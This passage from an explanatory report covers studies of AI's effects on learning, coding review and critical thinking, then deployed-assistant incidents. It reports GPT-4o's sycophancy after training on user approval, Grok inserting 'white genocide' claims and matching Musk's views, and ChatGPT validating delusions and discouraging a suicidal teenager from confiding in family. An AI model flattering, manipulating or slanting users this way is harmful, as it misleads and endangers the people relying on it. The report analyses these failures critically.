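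Students could have spent less time because they had become quicker at word problems, not because they were learning less. The researchers therefore also looked at a placement test on the same platform, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Some students take the test under supervision, and others take it alone. The researchers had about 12.2 million response times, but they measured accuracy only on questions that the system had assigned at random, using 6,698 supervised answers and 3,223 unsupervised ones.

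| Change on word problems, compared with graph problems | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 11.6% less | No clear change |
| Odds of a correct answer | 85% higher | 25% lower |

Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose students used to get 60% of word problems right, odds of 1.5. A 25% drop in the odds brings them down to about 1.13, or 53% right, and an 85% rise brings them up to about 2.8, or 74% right. So judging by the same kind of question, students would seem to have learned more if they took the test alone, and less if someone was watching.

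### What the graph problems help to rule out

Many things besides ChatGPT changed for students after 2022. Some had missed school during the pandemic, and colleges may have admitted different people. But a general decline in mathematics should have affected both graph and word problems, so the researchers could distinguish it from a change that affected only word problems. The supervised tests also make it unlikely that students had just become faster, because they should then have been faster under supervision too.

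This is strong evidence that many students used AI on unsupervised tests, and probably during practice too. The evidence that they learned less is weaker. The practice records and the placement tests cover different students, so we can't tell whether those who rushed through practice later did badly. The supervised result is also imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

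Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use during practice is the only explanation they can identify that predicts the whole pattern, including the rise in unsupervised results and the fall in supervised ones. However, the two changes could have separate causes. Students who copied answers from ChatGPT would raise the unsupervised results. If students had also become weaker readers for some other reason, their supervised results would fall more on word problems, which require more reading. AI use during practice is a simpler explanation, and it fits the experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to ChatGPT led to worse exam results. But the records alone can't rule out separate causes.

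The comparison will probably become less useful as AI improves. A model that can see the screen and control a browser can do graph problems too, so researchers will need to find other work that students cannot easily hand to an AI.

### Twice as much code at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 of their pull requests.

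The average developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting the same work into smaller pieces. AI was probably not the only cause. Comparing developers with their coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues attributed an increase of about 46% to AI, but this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

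The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, so the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%. He and colleagues describe the merged share as essentially flat. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or developers may have abandoned more of what the AI wrote. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

Human review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests at the company | Before | April 2026 |
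|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Yet people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. The number of reviewers rose by half, and each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month, as before, and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

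The steady revert rate doesn't show that this thinner review was good enough. The automated tools may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Human reviewers may never have caught many serious faults, in which case little was lost. Or faults may have gone unnoticed, and so not been reverted, because fewer people were reading the code. A change that makes a program harder to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

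A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Some evidence suggests that people examined AI code before approving it. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI received about 9% more human comments than the same authors' other pull requests of similar size, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The company could measure the quality of review directly by planting known faults and counting how many its reviewers find.

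Other projects may have less human review to begin with. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most of the pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. These records are consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' worry that people cannot keep up with what AI produces. But they do not show whether the developers became worse at programming without AI, because nobody tested that.

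### Surveys of critical thinking

Records show what people produced, but not how they thought about it. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 descriptions of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information). All the workers used AI tools at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

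According to the summary of the results in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), people reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. They reported more when they were confident that they could do it themselves or judge the AI's work. Their general trust in AI made no significant difference.

This does not show that confidence in AI made people think badly. If an assistant reliably turns meeting notes into a list of tasks, a quick check of the list makes sense. Lee and colleagues measured how much critical thinking people said they had done, not whether they had missed any mistakes. People who think highly of themselves may also rate both their ability and their critical thinking highly, which would link the two answers even if they checked no more than anyone else.

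Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) is often cited as evidence that AI weakens thinking. He surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. They also did more cognitive offloading, and he suggested that this explained the link.

The same result could appear even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 strong thinkers score 70 on a test and 100 weaker thinkers score 50. If 30 of the strong thinkers and 70 of the weaker ones use AI heavily, the heavy users average 56 and the others average 64. Suppose instead that everyone would have scored 64 without AI, and that heavy use lowers a person's score by eight points. The averages are again 56 and 64, so testing each person once would not show which case is true.

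Measuring cognitive offloading as well does not show whether AI use weakens thinking, because weaker thinkers might both offload more and use AI more. Age could also contribute to the link between AI use and lower scores. Gerlich found that younger people depended more on AI and scored lower on critical thinking, but many of them had not finished their education, which may affect their scores regardless of AI use.

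Both explanations could be true at once. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people who are less skilled than the AI delegate more and then lose skill as a result. Researchers could find out more by testing the same people several times. If AI use in January predicted a fall in scores by July among people who had started with equal scores, that would be better evidence of harm, though something else could still have caused both the AI use and the fall.

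### Daily users who feel more capable

People who use AI every day often say it has made them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, carried out between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about how they used AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

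Beacock and colleagues define agency as people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Participants said AI had made them better at getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people and finding their way through institutions. Koh, a father in Singapore, knew nothing about support for his autistic son until he used AI to learn about it. He then felt able to judge whether the clinicians were competent. Charmaine, also in Singapore, used AI to write emails and prepare for meetings, and credited it with her higher pay and the respect she now got from male colleagues.

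Some of these gains may well be real. Koh seems to have acquired knowledge he could use without the AI. But nobody tested what participants could do alone, and people cannot easily know how things would have gone without AI. One participant credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend, but she might have left him anyway. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some gains may be illusory, or may be more confidence without new skills. They also recruited only people who used chatbots daily, which leaves out anyone who had tried one and given up because it did not help.

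People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. Angela, an American who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, described her chatbot as an adviser and a "big sister". Nathan, a teacher with many friends, used his mainly for administration and lesson planning. Angela may have needed the help more, but she also had fewer people to tell her when the chatbot was wrong.

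Mistakes rarely put these users off. Ten hours before a meeting, a chatbot failed to produce the investor presentation it had promised Rhonda, who runs a small business. She made it herself and kept using the chatbot, which she also credited with helping her leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, noticed only after a long conversation that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He said he had never trusted it, but he still had not checked the figure in time.

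If people keep using an assistant because it makes them feel capable, their loyalty is weak evidence that its answers are accurate or serve their interests. That would be another reason to doubt that competition will protect them.

Many participants worried about their use of AI. Travis, an American who used it for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself that he was getting dumb. Lila repeatedly revised work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its version must be better than hers. Neither planned to stop using AI, and most participants thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

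### Why people misjudge how much they rely on AI

Some people don't admit to using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. In surveys, American high-school students report cheating about as much as they did before ChatGPT appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the times ALEKS recorded. Some students may be hiding their AI use, and others may not consider it cheating.

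Honest people also misreport their reliance on AI, as most did when Cheng and colleagues checked their accounts against their chat histories. Reliance is hard to remember because much of it consists of things a person did not do. Someone who reads a summary instead of a contract may remember reading about the contract, but she cannot remember a clause the summary left out.

An assistant's style can also make people overestimate how much they understand. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites research showing that people have more confidence in information that is easy to take in, and that merely searching online can make them feel more knowledgeable. A woman who has just read a clear explanation of her pension may therefore think she understands it until a colleague asks her about it and she finds she doesn't.

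Researchers can correct some of these errors by looking at the chats. Beacock and colleagues reviewed recent chats together with many of their participants, and in each country they also interviewed a friend or relative of each of four participants. A friend can confirm that someone speaks more confidently at work, but can't tell whether she could still do so without the assistant.

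## Incidents in deployed assistants

In 2025, assistants with millions of users showed some of the behaviour that researchers deliberately produce in experiments, and the companies had to explain publicly how it had happened. Their explanations describe decisions outsiders seldom see, though each company was also defending itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed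 ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It could have encouraged someone who was furious with her manager to resign at once.

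OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, describes the reward signals that score the model's answers during training, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

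The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. But changes that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest answer scores 3 points higher than a flattering one in training, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 1.2 points. If engineers test each change separately, the honest answer still leads by 1.8 points. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 points.

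OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the real weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company reached a simpler conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

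Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and let a small number of users try the new version, and the results of both looked good. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

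The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because its measures (thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use) captured much the same approval that had distorted the training. To find a mistake in a reward, a company has to measure something else, such as how often the assistant tells people that a bad plan is bad.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were also more likely to come back daily to the flattering version. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokeswoman said the company pays attention to it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is partly right, since people abandon useless tools. But Lange argues that measures tied to retention create a conflict of interest, and here the version that served users worse scored higher on this measure. It is unclear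 from the employees' accounts how much the measure counted in the final decision.

The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that most users disliked the update. Many others may have enjoyed the compliments, and milder flattery might never have caused an outcry. Some flattery remained after the rollback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

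OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, announce even small updates, and block releases over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

But the commercial pressure remained. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

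### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Thousands of people protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from that month with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as seeing it as a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person called it a partner in a creative business. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

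The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in a public protest. The percentages therefore describe the protest and cannot be applied to ChatGPT's users in general.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more of the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of daily users, which would at least double that estimate.

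According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the campaign, some supporters said the 0.1% figure understated demand because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not choose GPT-4o. More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters that February, with hundreds of paper cranes. By 11 October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. By then, some campaigners were asking only that OpenAI publish the model so that others could run it, or at least promise not to delete it. Developers can still use two versions from 2024 in their own products, but OpenAI plans to withdraw those on 14 January 2027.

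OpenAI had withdrawn the April update within days, and these users were not simply asking for it back. But one group of campaigners wants a version from March 2025, apparently the one Altman had also called too sycophantic, so the warmth people miss may be hard to separate from the flattery.

Some users believed GPT-4o had helped them greatly. One quoted in Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* credited it with a "renewed will to live". Such accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot show whether a less flattering assistant would have helped as much.

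These users wanted to keep GPT-4o, but retiring it may have been in their interests. OpenAI's stated reason was partly convenience, because it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

### Grok and South Africa

Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on Musk's social media platform, X. On 14 May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied with remarks about attacks on white farmers, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). Musk had often accused South African politicians of promoting such a genocide. South Africa's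 government strongly denies that one is taking place.

In 2025, xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. The company reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's standing instructions, stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

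This explanation is plausible. A company that wanted to spread its owner's opinions would gain little by inserting them into conversations about baseball, and xAI removed the instruction quickly. Golbeck thought someone had written the answer into Grok and made it appear far more often than intended.

But xAI was investigating itself, and it had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). Even if both explanations are true, its controls had failed twice in about three months. SpaceDaily reports that one user got a reply from Grok saying that its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the topic. This is weak evidence against xAI's account, because Grok may have been able to repeat its instructions but had no information about who had approved them.

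Whoever was responsible, a single edit changed what Grok told people across X within hours, without retraining the model. People noticed because the answers were so out of place. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, most readers would have had no reason to suspect it. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that such answers could then have changed some readers' minds.

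### Grok and its owner's opinions

xAI's assistant Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks days before the company released a new model, Grok 4, in July 2025. According to PC Gamer, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which would mean that users had manipulated it. He also blamed a faulty change to its instructions.

Users then discovered that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison bought a subscription to check. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and telling it to answer in one word. On his first attempt, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder (2025) reports that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and American immigration.

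Willison thought that xAI had probably not intended this, and the company's explanation is consistent with his view. In a statement of 15 July quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, because xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk had said and tried to match that. The company changed Grok's instructions to prevent this and published the details.

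The explanation is consistent with The Decoder's report that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk's views. It also means that an assistant can come to favour its owner without being told to. Either way, a user who asks for an independent answer gets one based on the owner's opinions.

The incident also exposed a limit of the reform xAI had promised in May. Publishing the standing instructions lets outsiders check them for political bias, but in this case they contained no biased instruction. People caught the problem because Grok 4 displayed its searches. If it had hidden them, Willison would have seen only a one-word answer and could not have known where it came from.

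### A false belief in a long exchange

In 2025 ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe his case and others. In one, ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Some people were caught up in such conversations for a few hours and others for weeks or months.

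Few people could check a claim about new mathematics by themselves, and ChatGPT presented its claims fluently and with authority. ChatGPT's advice also gave the recruiter a way to act on the supposed discovery, at some risk to his reputation.

Part of the danger of long conversations is that a model usually receives the earlier conversation, including its own replies, along with each new message. If it has already praised a formula 20 times, another enthusiastic reply fits that history better than a sudden retraction does. The user may also find it harder to doubt a conclusion after spending many hours on it. The same pattern appeared in Claude's logs, where some users returned with larger theories after Claude had confirmed smaller ones.

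OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. An assistant with a constant 5% chance of challenging a false belief in each reply would have about a 99.4% chance of challenging it at least once in 100 replies. But if the assistant becomes less likely to object as the conversation goes on, it may never do so, and a company that tests it only on short exchanges will overestimate how safe it is.

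Challenging a user once may also do little good if the assistant goes back to agreeing in its next reply. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, said GPT-5 still failed to detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

### Lawsuits over long conversations

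In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide that April sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had periodically suggested that he call a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. Seven more suits followed in November, accusing GPT-4o of emotionally manipulating users in long conversations, according to 量子位. By the end of that month OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits.

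A court has to test the allegations in these suits. A chat record can show what the assistant wrote, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Neither proves that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Someone may turn to a chatbot because he is already in a crisis, and he might have come to harm without it. But an assistant can make an existing crisis worse, for example by discouraging someone from confiding in people who could help.

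Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that researchers cannot get, because courts can order a company to hand over internal records. OpenAI's records could show what it knew about the risks of long conversations, and whether concern about losing users affected how it handled those risks.

### From single cases to general claims

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its assistant flatter users, and the company later said that training on users' approval had probably contributed. This makes it hard to dismiss the idea that such training can have this effect in a commercial assistant. Incidents also show how companies respond. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but it had overruled its own testers to release it. xAI published its assistant's instructions only after someone had misused them.

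Reported cases are a poor guide to how often incidents happen. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the reported crises affected roughly one user in 16 million. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because reporters can find only a small part of what happens in private conversations.

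OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about one in 1,400, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might have been ill even without ChatGPT, so this figure does not measure harm done by the assistant either. The two figures differ by a factor of about 11,000, and neither was compared with a figure for similar people who did not use an assistant.

The public also hears mostly about faults that are easy to see. If a recruitment site's assistant left out the best vacancy, probably nobody would complain.
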